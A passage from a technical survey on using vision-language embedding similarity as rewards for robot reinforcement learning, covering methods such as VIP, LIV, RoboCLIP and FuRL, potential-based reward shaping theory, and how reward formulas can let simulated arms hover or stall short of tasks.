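When a task requires the robot to change something in the world, such as opening a door or a window, the similarity score may respond mostly to the robot itself. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated arm in Meta-World, a widely used set of manipulation tasks, using the cosine similarity between LIV's embeddings of the camera image and the instruction as the reward. On the window-closing task, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. On the door-opening task, it moved to where it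 would be after opening the door, but left the door shut.

The door case looks like misalignment. A gripper in its final position apparently resembles the finished task more than a gripper on the handle does, even though the door has not moved. The window case could be either problem. The set-up is unclear because the text describes these arms as trained on similarity alone, while the picture's caption also mentions a success reward. This doesn't matter for the door, because that arm never succeeded during training and so could not have received a success reward.

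The similarity reward alone gave 0% success on all ten Meta-World tasks. The success reward alone averaged 37%, and the two together averaged 28%. Adding the similarity score raised success at reaching a target position from 60% to 80%, but lowered success at opening a door from 50% to 0%. With CLIP in place of LIV, the average was 38%, about the same as with no similarity score. With five training runs per task, small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the raw score helped overall.

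Fu and colleagues then corrected the score by training two small networks on top of the frozen embeddings, so that images from successful attempts score above images from failed ones, and later images in a successful attempt score above earlier ones. To find the first successes, they let the arm take turns with a second learner that received only the success reward. Taking turns alone raised the average success rate from 28% to 54%, and the full method raised it to 76%. Performance improved this much even though the arm still received the score itself at every step, rather than the change in it. In these tasks, then, poor exploration and a poor ranking of states explain much of the original failure.

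No method in that comparison solved peg insertion or pick-and-place. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the need to master several subtasks in a row. *Reward-Zero* (2026) gives another reason why peg insertion is hard. In its simulated task, the peg is about 2 cm across, or about 7 pixels in the 224 × 224 image that CLIP receives. The whole peg fits inside one of the patches into which that version of CLIP divides the image. The score rose reliably as a cabinet drawer opened, because a drawer changes much more of the image.

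Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, used CLIP to compare images from five Meta-World tasks with all five task instructions. Correct pairs scored barely higher than mismatched ones, which suggests that CLIP did not reliably recognise the tasks. The image embeddings also clustered more by camera angle than by task. During a successful button press, the score fluctuated and often dropped as the gripper neared the button. An arm rewarded with this score may therefore get the most reward by stopping short of the button.

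To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues trained CLIP further on 500 images taken from different camera angles, split each task into stages with a goal image for each, and reduced the parts of the embedding unrelated to the change between a stage's start and goal. They also added a soft threshold, because they argue that irrelevant movements earn small positive scores, which an agent can accumulate instead of making progress. They recorded the scores of the first 10,000 steps, set the threshold so that a chosen share of them fell below it, and shrank all scores under the threshold towards zero.

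Without the threshold, the agent learned door opening more slowly, and its performance on the button task collapsed during training. This is consistent with an agent collecting small rewards from bad states, but the evidence is indirect because a learning curve does not show what the arm was doing. The full method learned faster and more reliably than earlier similarity rewards on eight tasks. It matched a reward hand-written from the simulator's internal state on pressing a button and closing a window, and outperformed it on pushing an object and opening a door. A state above the threshold still earns reward at every step, so the design reduces the reward from bad states without removing the incentive to stay in good ones.

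Raw similarity can serve as a reward for text as well as images. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) includes it among several ways of getting a reward from a pretrained model. In text environments, a small sentence encoder compares the current text with a description of the goal, and in image environments, CLIP does the same with the current image. Misalignment is likely here as well, for example when a web page repeats the words of the instruction before the agent has done anything, but this is only a prediction.

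### Paying once

When an agent can earn reward repeatedly from the same good state, the designer can prevent this by rewarding changes in similarity instead. The literature describes three other methods, each with a drawback.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned CLIP's score into a yes-or-no signal. They computed the probability that the image matches the goal rather than other possible goals, much as MineCLIP does. If the probability passes a threshold, the agent receives 1 and the episode ends; otherwise it receives 0. The agents had to find, lift or place objects in a simulated house and open apps on a simulated Android phone.

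The team recorded real success separately and did not use it in training. Real success rose along with the CLIP reward, though a steady gap remained between the two because CLIP made mistakes. The team reported no reward hacking, which they define as real success falling while the CLIP reward keeps rising, within the amount of training they ran. Across evaluators from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, larger ones were more accurate on recordings and produced better agents. Describing the goal as an end state ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") worked better than phrasing it as a command ("Open [TASK]").

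Under this rule, the agent can't collect more reward by lingering, because the first reward ends the episode. But it gets no guidance until it crosses the threshold, and a harmless improvement from 0.1 to 0.4 may go unrewarded. A false positive is also more harmful in one respect, because it gives the full reward and ends the episode before the agent can finish the task.

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewards the agent only at the end of each episode. A video model embeds the whole attempt, 128 steps reduced to 32 frames, and the reward is the dot product of that embedding with the embedding of a sentence or of one demonstration video. With a sentence as the goal, a simulated robot arm learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. Its task reward was more than double that of two imitation methods that learned from a single demonstration.

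Training has to identify which of the arm's 128 actions earned the reward. The score depends on how the arm moved as well as on where things ended up. In one kitchen task, the demonstrator twirled the wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained arm copied the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. When Sontakke and colleagues used CLIP to score only the last image, the reward gave no useful signal. They suspect that a still image carries too little information about movement.

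On harder tasks, the arm sometimes approached the object without completing the task. An agent that does this may not have learned the last part. The behavior looks the same as lingering, but *RoboCLIP* gives only one reward per episode, so the arm cannot have been collecting a reward at every step. Sontakke and colleagues turned the partial successes into complete ones by fine-tuning on one demonstration that included the actions.

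A third rule still gives similarity rewards during the episode, but only when the score reaches a new maximum for that episode. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, used this rule with MineCLIP scores to train DECKARD, a Minecraft agent that collects and crafts items. The agent also receives a reward of 1 when it obtains the item. If it just stares at a tree, it reaches a new maximum at most a few times and then receives no reward.

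DECKARD's formula gives a reward of 0.005 times the whole amount by which the smoothed score exceeds 21, whereas *Fiatlux*'s climbing reward counts only the gain over the previous record. Under DECKARD's formula, an agent that goes from 21 to 25 in one jump receives 0.02, while one that gets there in four equal steps receives 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.05. In theory this favors slow improvement, but these rewards are so small compared with the reward of 1 for the item that the difference is unlikely to matter in practice.

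A more serious problem is that the agent gets no reward for keeping what it has gained or for regaining it. In fights, *RL-GPT* rewarded the character for coming closer to the target than ever before. Mining a block requires standing next to it for several steps, so for that task *RL-GPT* rewarded staying close instead. *MineDojo*'s hand-written reward for hunting cows was also based on record closeness, but it reset the record after every hit because the cow runs away and the character has to catch it again. Records also make the reward depend on the past. The same view can earn a reward on the first visit and not on the second, and a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell the two visits apart.

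### The sign of the score

As the drawer example showed, positive scores discourage an agent from ending the episode, and negative scores encourage it to end the episode in any way it can, even if the scores rank states correctly.

Rocamonde and colleagues changed two standard test problems. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Any positive reward, even a constant one, teaches balancing because the only way to earn more is to keep the episode going. Meaningless rewards from CLIP could therefore have appeared to work, so they removed the early ending and ran every episode for 200 steps. In MountainCar, they made the goal a state that the car cannot leave, so that nothing after its arrival could affect the return.

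The sign effect happens to favour the task in CartPole but works against it in the drawer example, where success ends the episode. The staring agents in Minecraft are consistent with that prediction but do not establish it, because there is no evidence that they could have finished the task and held back. None of the studies above describes an agent that had learned to finish and then delayed finishing to keep collecting reward. Negative distances should encourage an early crash, but this is also only a prediction, since none of these studies reports one.

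Designers cannot always tell the reward's sign from its formula either. A cosine can be positive or negative, and Zhou and colleagues found that LIV's scores stayed below zero throughout a successful button press, as did the scores from *FuRL*'s repaired version. An arm that receives such a score gains nothing by prolonging an episode. If every episode has the same length, the sign has no effect, because adding a constant to the score adds the same amount to every policy's return. The humanoid's episodes always lasted 100 steps, so it could not gain by falling over early or delaying the pose.

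## Robots trained on the change in embedding distance alone

The Minecraft agents that stared at portals received the score itself as a reward. VIP's robots received only the change in the score, with no separate reward for success. This was often enough to train a robot with VIP's embedding, but the same reward formula mostly failed with several other embeddings.

### A distance learned from videos without actions

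Ma and colleagues trained VIP on about 72,000 clips, or 4.3 million frames, from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday tasks. They treated both whole clips and segments cut from within them as attempts to reach their own last frame, so one clip supplied many goals.

One way to learn from such attempts is to look for the policy that reaches the goal soonest while staying close to what the people did. That requires a record of their actions, which a video lacks. Ma and colleagues avoided this requirement by using the problem's dual, a standard tool in optimisation. The dual of a constrained problem is a partner problem with one unknown for each constraint. Here the constraints relate how often each situation occurs to how often the situations before it occur, and the unknowns are values, meaning the discounted reward expected from a frame onward. If every action has one definite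 outcome, the dual involves only a frame, the next frame and the goal, so it needs no record of actions.

With VIP's reward of −1 per step, a frame k steps before the goal should have the value

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = −(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

VIP has no separate network for these values. It uses −d(o), where d(o) is the embedding distance from frame o to the goal. With the γ of 0.98 that Ma and colleagues used in training, the ideal distance is 1 for a frame one step before the goal, 9.1 for ten steps and 31.8 for fifty. Under the plain difference, the first of those fifty steps would earn a reward of 0.37 and the last would earn 1.

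The training loss, as the released code computes it, has two parts:

(1 − γ) d(first frame) + log of the average of exp(1 + γ d(next frame) − d(frame))

The first part pulls the opening frame of a clip towards its last frame. The second part takes pairs of neighbouring frames from the middle. Its exponent is zero when a frame is exactly one discounted step further from the goal than the next frame, and it grows when the next frame is too far from the goal. Training therefore pushes each middle frame further out than the one after it. An older method, time-contrastive learning, pulls together frames that are close in time and pushes others apart. In a small test on videos of a sliding cabinet door, the older method's distances to the last frame rose and dipped many times, while VIP's fell smoothly.

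Ma and colleagues also prove that the distance falls at every step of a shortest path to the goal if it matches the true value exactly. They expect something similar in practice because people in videos usually do tasks fairly directly. The proof doesn't cover states off the shortest path, such as when a gripper has missed the handle, and an untrained robot spends most of its time in these states.

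In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that this loss has no minimum. If every ideal distance is multiplied by c, the loss for a clip of N steps is 1 − cγ^N, so stretching the embedding always lowers it. A uniform stretch does not harm the reward, since it multiplies every difference by the same number, but training may not settle on a useful solution. Liu and colleagues saw runs that ended near a stretched version of the ideal distances, although the loss does not guarantee this.

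### Adding sentences as goals

LIV extends VIP's method to accept sentences as well as goal images. Ma and colleagues started from the observation that VIP's loss reduces to CLIP's when the goal is a sentence and the video is a single repeated frame.

LIV therefore adds CLIP's loss to VIP's, and the CLIP loss places a clip's last frame near the sentence describing it. The main training run used 90,000 captioned clips from EPIC-KITCHENS, a set of kitchen videos, and also applied VIP's loss directly to the sentences. LIV uses cosine similarity, which cannot go below −1, but the values in VIP's loss can fall to −50 when γ = 0.98, so Ma and colleagues divide the cosine by 1 − γ.

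In videos of robots, which were not in LIV's training data, the distance to the goal often fell as the task advanced. The distance changed less smoothly when the goal was a sentence than when it was an image, and in some videos the distance to the sentence did not follow progress at all.

### A simulated kitchen and a planner

Ma and colleagues tested VIP in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm opens a microwave, slides a cabinet door or turns on a light. They used 12 tasks, three camera positions and three random seeds, for 108 runs per encoder. The gripper starts near the object and has 50 steps in the easy version, while in the hard version it starts above the stove and has 100 steps.

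The other encoders were R3M, CLIP and two networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, one using labels and the other without them. All the encoders used the ResNet50 architecture. For each one, the reward was just the decrease in embedding distance to the goal image.

In the first experiment, a planner chose the arm's movements, so there was no policy to train. The planner, MPPI (model-predictive path integral control), generates many random variations of a short sequence of actions, runs each one in the simulator, and adds up its rewards. It then averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those that scored well. The arm carries out the first action of the averaged sequence, and MPPI repeats the process from the new state. In this experiment, MPPI tried 32 sequences of 12 actions at each step.

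The 12 rewards add up to the last frame's score minus the first frame's. All 32 sequences start from the same frame, so their ranking depends only on where they end, as Ma and colleagues note in their appendix. The planner would have made the same choices if it had received only the last frame's raw score. Adding up the raw scores over all 12 frames could give a different ranking, because a sequence that reaches a good view early can score highly on more frames.

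The planner solved about 30% of the tasks with VIP's reward, and VIP was the only encoder that allowed much progress on the hard version. When Ma and colleagues let the planner try more sequences at each step, success rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with R3M and the label-trained ResNet.

Lingering cannot explain that fall, because time spent in a good view along the way adds nothing to a sequence's reward. A larger search is better at finding high-scoring final frames, but with these encoders a high score often had little to do with the task. With several encoders, the arm moved further, on average, from its pose in the goal image. The difference form did not prevent this, because it keeps the encoder's ranking of final states.

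The choice of training videos doesn't explain VIP's lead. R3M also learned from Ego4D, and two other encoders that Ma and colleagues trained on the same videos did much worse than VIP, although one of them improved as the search grew. A simpler way of learning values from the videos, without pulling the first and last frames together in the embedding, beat the earlier encoders in the easy version but fell well behind VIP in the hard one.

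In the second experiment, a policy learned by trial and error for 500,000 steps in the easy version and a million in the hard one. VIP reached 40% success overall, again well ahead of the others. A learner that used VIP's embedding as its input but received a reward only on success solved nothing, and even knowing every object's exact position did not help.

Each encoder in this experiment supplied both the reward and the learner's visual input, so either could have caused a poor result. A separate test used the encoders only for input, with robots imitating demonstrations instead of learning from a reward. R3M's embedding gave 55.9% success and VIP's 53.6%, which suggests that the reward was the main problem for R3M.

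Ma and colleagues did not run raw distance as a per-step reward with the same encoder, either for VIP or later for LIV, so they did not directly test their claim that the difference form makes learning more efficient and robust.

### Bumps in the distance curve

A robot can fail if the score gets worse on the way to the goal, even when the finished task has the best score. Ma and colleagues call a rise in the distance to the goal a bump. When the reward is only the change in distance, a correct move that causes a bump receives a negative reward.

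They counted bumps in videos of a real robot doing its tasks, each 50 frames long.

| Encoder | Share of steps with a negative reward |
|---|---|
| VIP | 24% |
| R3M | 32% |
| ResNet50, trained with labels | 37% |
| ResNet50, trained without labels | 38% |
| CLIP | 44% |

CLIP's reward thus had the wrong sign on nearly half the steps of a correct performance, and even VIP's did on about 12 steps in each video. The size of the rewards also matters. VIP's were mostly small and positive, with almost none of the extreme positive or negative values that R3M sometimes gave.

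Whether a bump stops the robot depends on how far ahead the learner or planner looks. Without discounting, a loss that the robot later recovers doesn't change the total reward. But MPPI looked only 12 steps ahead, so a bump lasting longer than that makes every sequence that enters it look worse than staying put. A shorter bump can also stop the robot if none of the random sequences gets all the way through it. A learner that explores by trial and error can get stuck too if it backs away at the first negative reward and never finds out what follows.

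Raw similarity keeps the trap and can make it worse. In the earlier drawer example, where the score dips from 0.28 to 0.10 for ten steps before reaching 0.30, going through the dip gains 0.02 under the undiscounted plain difference. Under raw similarity, the arm earns 0.18 less than it would by hovering on each of the ten steps, or 1.80 less in total. It then gains only 0.02 per step over hovering, so it needs 90 steps in front of the open drawer to break even, and it can't do so if the episode ends when the drawer opens.

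Some temporary rises in embedding distance are accurate. In one video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, LIV's distance rose midway through the task, when the robot was lifting the hat higher than necessary. A negative reward was reasonable there.

Other bumps in the reward are unavoidable for any score based on a single image. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, places an object inside and withdraws. The hand looks the same four steps before the end and one step before it, so a model trained to predict the remaining steps gives both frames the average, 2.5. The predicted distances along a correct path are then 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5 and 0, so two of the five moves earn a negative reward. A model that receives several recent frames can distinguish the two moments.

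### Four tasks on a real robot

For their real-robot tests, Ma and colleagues used recorded demonstrations and no trial and error. They trained the robot with reward-weighted regression, which weights each recorded action by the exponential of its reward, so that the robot copies most closely the moves that brought the image nearer to the goal. The usual way to learn from demonstrations gives every action equal weight.

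Each task had 20 demonstrations, except closing a drawer, which had 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts. Each success rate comes from 10 trials.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, equal weights | R3M, weighted | R3M, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle to a line | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
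| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A gap of 10 or 20 points means little with ten trials, but weighting by VIP's reward improved success on all four tasks by 40 to 70 points. R3M's reward helped on the two pushing tasks and made no difference on the melon and towel tasks. When Ma and colleagues trained VIP's encoder from scratch on each task's own recordings, without the human videos, success was 0% on every task, and the safety system stopped the arm in almost every trial. The 20 or 30 recordings were apparently too few for the encoder to learn a usable distance.

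This experiment uses the difference to weight recorded actions. Each weight depends on the reward of one step, so rewards don't add up or cancel over the episode. A raw score would give the largest weights to actions near the end of a successful recording, because the image already resembles the goal by then. The difference can give a large weight to a decisive move in the middle, such as gripping the edge of the towel. That is a sound reason to prefer the difference for this kind of learning, but it is unrelated to lingering, which a robot that only copies recorded actions cannot discover.

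### Planning towards a sentence

Ma and colleagues also tested LIV's reward with planners, using sentences as goals. In FrankaKitchen, a fixed opening movement brought the gripper close to the object, and the planner then tried 128 sequences of 50 actions in the simulator. In Meta-World, the planner tried 200 sequences of 20 actions, and a separate neural network predicted what the camera would show. The "fine-tuned" models were trained further on recordings from the same environment. The comparisons also included LOREL, a classifier that predicts whether the change from the first image to the current one fits the instruction.

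| Reward model | Meta-World | Meta-World, larger search | FrankaKitchen | FrankaKitchen, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | 29.7% | 34.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 55.2% | 57.8% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | 18.2% | 14.7% | 0.0% | not reported |
| R3M | 18.3% | 18.1% | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 43.9% | 50.8% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| LOREL | 47.9% | 55.4% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Without fine-tuning, LIV was the best of the three general-purpose models in Meta-World but close to useless in the simulated kitchen, where its embedding did not connect the sentences with the scene. Fine-tuning made it the best overall.

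R3M did slightly better with a random sentence than with the correct one (last column), so the instruction was not guiding the arm. R3M was trained to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, which usually look more different. Ma and colleagues conclude that the score rewards any visible change in the scene. In the kitchen, where the arm starts beside the right object, changing something is often enough to complete the task. In Meta-World, even random movements shift objects, and R3M's advantage disappeared. Taking differences cannot fix such a score, because the arm is rewarded just as much for changing the wrong thing.

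A larger search improved the results of most of the fine-tuned models and slightly lowered those of CLIP and R3M. This agrees with the VIP experiment but is weaker evidence, since CLIP's 3.5-point drop is smaller than the spread between its runs.

In these tests, the planned sequences were as long as the whole attempt and only the last image counted, so bumps in the middle of the distance curve did not affect the result. This may explain why fine-tuning CLIP with its own loss raised its Meta-World result from 18.2% to 30.7%. That training left the scores of intermediate frames uneven, but it moved the final frames closer to their sentences, which was enough for the planner. The uneven scores would have affected a robot learning step by step.

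### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained VIP on 100 successful videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks. They gave it the same CLIP-trained vision network as their own method, TimeRewarder, which takes two frames and predicts how much of the task lies between them. Half of TimeRewarder's training comes from pairs in reverse order, for which the correct prediction is negative. Its reward is the prediction for two neighbouring frames, so it estimates the change directly without first scoring each frame.

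In one failed attempt to open a window, the arm made the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP's score rose anyway, while TimeRewarder's rose only when the arm moved the window. In another attempt, the arm gripped a basketball but never lifted it, and VIP's score did not reflect the partial progress. VIP's distances were also less regular on new videos than on its training videos.

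The arms then learned by trial and error from each model's reward together with a reward for success. TimeRewarder outperformed VIP on all ten tasks, even when VIP used its original type of network. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks. Without the success reward, the arms had begun to complete parts of the tasks after 200,000 training steps but had not succeeded at any. VIP's kitchen policies trained for two and a half to five times as many steps, so the failure of this shorter run does not rule out learned progress working alone.

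*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of measuring progress while training a large robot policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The policy attempts a task several times, and a failed attempt receives a higher reward if its video is closer to those of the policy's own successful attempts in an embedding space. The main method used embeddings from V-JEPA 2, a model trained on large amounts of video to predict how a scene develops. The alternatives were ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder, and a direct comparison of pixels.

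On recordings of successful attempts, progress rose on 99% of steps with V-JEPA 2, 84% with ImageBind and 50% with pixels. In VIP's terms, those are bump rates of about 1%, 16% and 50%. But the comparison favors the two video embeddings. For them, Fei and colleagues embedded the video from its start to the current frame and measured its distance to the embedding of the full video. That distance should shrink almost automatically as the shorter video grows into the full one. The pixel method compared only single frames with the last frame. The 1% also isn't comparable to VIP's 24%, which came from single frames.

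The comparison between V-JEPA 2 and ImageBind is fairer because both rewards were calculated the same way. With ImageBind's reward, success rose quickly at first but levelled off at around 85%. With V-JEPA 2's reward, it kept rising, and in the main experiments average success across all four groups of LIBERO tasks went from 48.9% to 99.2%. Learning was very slow with a reward based on pixels.

Each attempt in these simulated runs received one reward for the whole video, so the result concerns the embedding, not the choice between rewarding the level of progress and rewarding its change. For five tasks on a real arm, Fei and colleagues used the step-to-step increase in progress to decide which recorded actions the robot should copy most closely, much as VIP's team had. The success rate was higher than with plain imitation by a relative 67% for one policy and 87% for another. They did not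 test weighting the actions by the level of progress, so the gain cannot be attributed to the difference form in particular.

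## Adding the change in score to a task reward

In VIP's experiments, the change in embedding distance was the robot's only reward, so any error in the evaluator's ranking of states became an error in the goal. If the designer also has a task reward, such as one from a sensor on the drawer or a person pressing a button, that reward can define success while the score serves as a hint the robot can learn from before it first succeeds.

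### The invariance theorem

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a hint of one particular form can't change which policies are best. Let r be the task reward and let Φ be any function that gives each state a number within fixed limits. The learner receives

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is also the discount factor in its return. A policy is then best under this combined reward exactly when it is best under r alone.

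The proof is the cancellation from the return formula. Because the reward and the return share the same γ, the scores of all the states in between drop out, and over T steps the added terms come to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains of the added reward, and the robot cannot influence it. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. This holds for any set of policies, including those whose only input is a camera image.

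The proof doesn't require the score to be accurate. In the drawer example, the useless pose scored 0.33 and the open drawer 0.30. With γ = 0.99, a task reward of 1 for opening the drawer at step 20, and the final score counted as zero, opening the drawer returns 0.83 − 0.20 = 0.63. Holding the pose forever returns −0.20. If random numbers replaced the scores, the difference between the two returns would still be 0.83.

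Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward depends on the state, action and next state but doesn't have this form, there is some environment and task reward for which it changes the best policy. Such a reward may still leave the best policy unchanged in a given task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### Learning speed

The theorem is of no use without a task reward, because all policies then tie. It also doesn't guarantee how fast the robot learns. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps a table of action values, adding the discounted difference has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) and adding nothing. The score is therefore an initial guess at how good each state is. If the guess equals the true best return from every state, the best action receives zero on average and every worse action receives a negative amount, so one step is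 enough to tell them apart. If the guess favours the useless pose, the robot may spend all of its training there.

*Event2Reward* illustrates how much the quality of the guess matters. Its formula follows the theorem closely. The progress model stays frozen while the robot learns, terminal states have zero potential, and the discounted difference is unclipped. To train the progress model, the team marked stalls, setbacks and recoveries in recordings of real robots. If a cup slips from the gripper, for example, the model must give a lower score just after the slip than just before it.

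In a controlled experiment on four simulated household tasks, robots' average success rate over the whole training run was 36.7% when the progress model had learned from both these comparisons and elapsed time in successful videos. It was 19.6% when the model had learned from elapsed time alone.

The team then compared several rewards on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with the same starting policy and training budget for each.

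| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| With Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

On the Goal tasks, robots with Robometer's reward ended ten points below robots that had only the task reward. Even a reward that meets every condition of the theorem can lead to a gap like this, because the theorem is about the best policies, and these robots were still learning when training stopped.

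On real robots, 30 minutes of training with Event2Reward gave 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for the task reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 66.7%.

### Where the episode ends

The robot does influence the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which remains when an episode ends. Grześ dealt with this case in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The remedy, as mentioned earlier, is to set the potential to zero at terminal states, regardless of the evaluator's score for the final image.

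A made-up example shows the harm of leaving the potential nonzero at the end of an episode. In this example, success takes 100 steps, earns a task reward of 1 and ends in a state with score 1. With γ = 0.99 and the starting score left out, the discounted return for success is 0.37 from the task reward plus 0.37 from the final score, or 0.74. Knocking the object off the table at step 10 also ends the episode, and the evaluator mistakenly gives that final image a score of 0.9. The accident's return is 0.81, which is higher than the return for success. With zero potential at both endings, the return is 0.37 for success and 0 for the accident.

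Many learning algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. That estimate already contains −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term, so the designer should leave the final score unchanged. Setting it to zero would penalise the robot for being in a high-scoring state when time runs out. If the time limit is part of the task and no later reward counts, the final potential should be zero.

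Setting the added reward to zero on the last step is different from setting the potential to zero there. *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits a long task into subtasks and uses a small network to estimate progress within the current one. The potential is roughly the share of the whole task completed so far. The added reward is the unclipped discounted difference in potential, except on the last step, including a time-out, where it is zero. If the potential were zero there instead, the last added reward would be −Φ(s_(T−1)), which would cancel what the robot had accumulated from earlier progress. With a zero reward, the robot keeps γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) in its discounted return.

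The potential left over at the end of an episode acts as partial credit, which can favour a cautious policy. For example, ignoring discounting, one policy might finish the task in 30% of attempts and fall back to a potential of 0.2 in the rest. Its potential is close to 1 just before it succeeds, so each success earns about 2, including the task reward of 1. This policy averages about 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74. A policy that always stalls at 0.8 averages 0.80, so it scores higher even though it never succeeds.

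*AtomicRL* limits this problem by reducing the weight of the added reward during training, optionally to zero. The network sometimes fails to give a valid estimate. The added reward for that step is then zero, and the program keeps the last valid score for the next comparison. Each skipped step leaves only (1 − γ) times that score uncancelled.

Zhang and colleagues tested the shaping reward on a deliberately weak starting policy. The reward raised success from 78.2% to 81.8% with a standard learning algorithm, and from 87.8% to 89.0% with their own method of assigning credit to subtasks. Reducing the reward's weight over time gave 89.6%. Each figure comes from 500 test episodes, so chance could move it by a point or two. Most of the improvement came from the change in credit assignment.

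### One discount and one reading per state

The γ in the reward must match the γ in the return, which is easy to get wrong when a robot outputs several motor commands at once. If the learner discounts every command by 0.99 and the evaluator produces a score only once every eight commands, the added reward should use 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. If the learner counts the eight commands as one step, the added reward should use 0.99.

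The score added when the agent enters a state must equal the score subtracted when it leaves. An evaluator that samples its answer at random, or crops the image differently each time, can give the same state two different scores, and the difference stays in the return. *AtomicRL* avoids this by storing the first score and reusing it.

The evaluator may even change while the robot learns. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), let the potential depend on time as well as state:

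γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

The cancellation still holds because each moment still has one score. But the result doesn't cover a learner that replays stored experience with old rewards attached. Such a learner may score one step with an older version of the evaluator and the next step with the current version, so the state they share has two different scores. The designer can avoid this by recomputing all stored rewards after each change to the evaluator, or by freezing the evaluator.

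Scores that depend on recent video pass the same test. *Event2Reward*'s model takes the first image, a short history and the current view, and outputs one score per moment. The starting score still doesn't depend on what the robot does next. The added reward may be harder to predict for a policy that receives only the current image, because two identical views can have different histories, but the ranking of policies doesn't change.

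*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) applies the formula to simulated football. The potential is CLIP's cosine similarity between a picture of the pitch and a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics", and it is set to zero at the final step. A larger model is given a replay of the last episode and may choose a different sentence for later training. Changing the sentence between episodes is harmless, but by the printed formula, a change mid-episode would break the cancellation unless the program kept the old sentence's score for the current state.

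With several learners, the theorem guarantees that the Nash equilibria stay the same. These are combinations of policies where no player gains by changing only its own policy. This guarantee is in tension with the purpose of the method, because Ma and colleagues want play that looks sensible to people as well as winning. If the potential leaves the equilibria unchanged, it can't make an unnatural but winning style any less optimal. It can only influence which equilibrium the players find, or how they play before they reach one.

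### Clipping, squashing and gating

Setting negative changes to zero lets a robot earn reward by approaching and retreating, as the drawer example showed. If the score is noisy, the robot would earn reward even without moving. Less obvious modifications to the formula cause similar problems.

*LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses two potentials. One measures how well the current image matches the instruction and a goal image. The other measures how well the current image matches a short structured account of what went wrong, which a vision-language model writes after each attempt. The added reward combines the discounted differences of the two potentials.

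The program first passes each difference through the function tanh, which leaves small values nearly proportional and flattens large ones. Small gains can then outweigh one large loss of the same total size. If the function flattens at around 0.1, ten rises of 0.05 add about 4.6 in total, while a single drop of 0.5 subtracts only about 1.0.

The second potential has a further problem because its written account depends on the whole attempt. The robot's later actions therefore affect the score of its starting state, so the term −Φ(s₀) is no longer the same for every policy. The program also gives extra weight to changes near selected key frames, and the layers that compute the scores keep training while the robot learns.

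*LAGEA* adds the change-in-score reward only on steps where the task has not succeeded. A robot therefore gets no added reward on the step that enters the successful state, but it does get one on the step that leaves. If a neighbouring state has a higher score, the robot earns a small bonus for leaving that is not deducted when it returns.

The relative sizes of the two rewards also limit the effect of these leftovers. The task reward is −1 on an unsuccessful step and 1 on a successful one, and the added reward's size stays below 1. The total for an unsuccessful step is therefore always negative, however the robot moves. This makes it hard to gain reward by hovering or going in circles, but it is a weaker guarantee than invariance. A long route to success could still earn less in total than an easier route with more added reward along the way.

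Chowdhury and colleagues report that *LAGEA* averaged 70.4% success on ten Meta-World tasks with varying goal positions, compared with 64.6% for FuRL and 49.8% for the task reward alone. On four tasks from another simulator, the figures were 51.7%, 44.2% and 34.2%. *LAGEA* adds both written feedback and a new formula to FuRL, so we can't tell from the gain whether differences are better than levels.

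*Reward-Zero* departs further from the theorem. Its reward for a step is

base reward + β × activation(Φ) × (1 + increase in Φ)

where the activation climbs from 0 to 1 as the score passes a threshold, and the increase counts as zero when the score falls. A robot that stands still has an increase of zero, so it receives β times the activation again at every step. One that raises its score by 0.05 in a step gets only 5% more than one that stands still at the same score. The base reward can be either the score or its change, but this second part is a raw reward in both cases.

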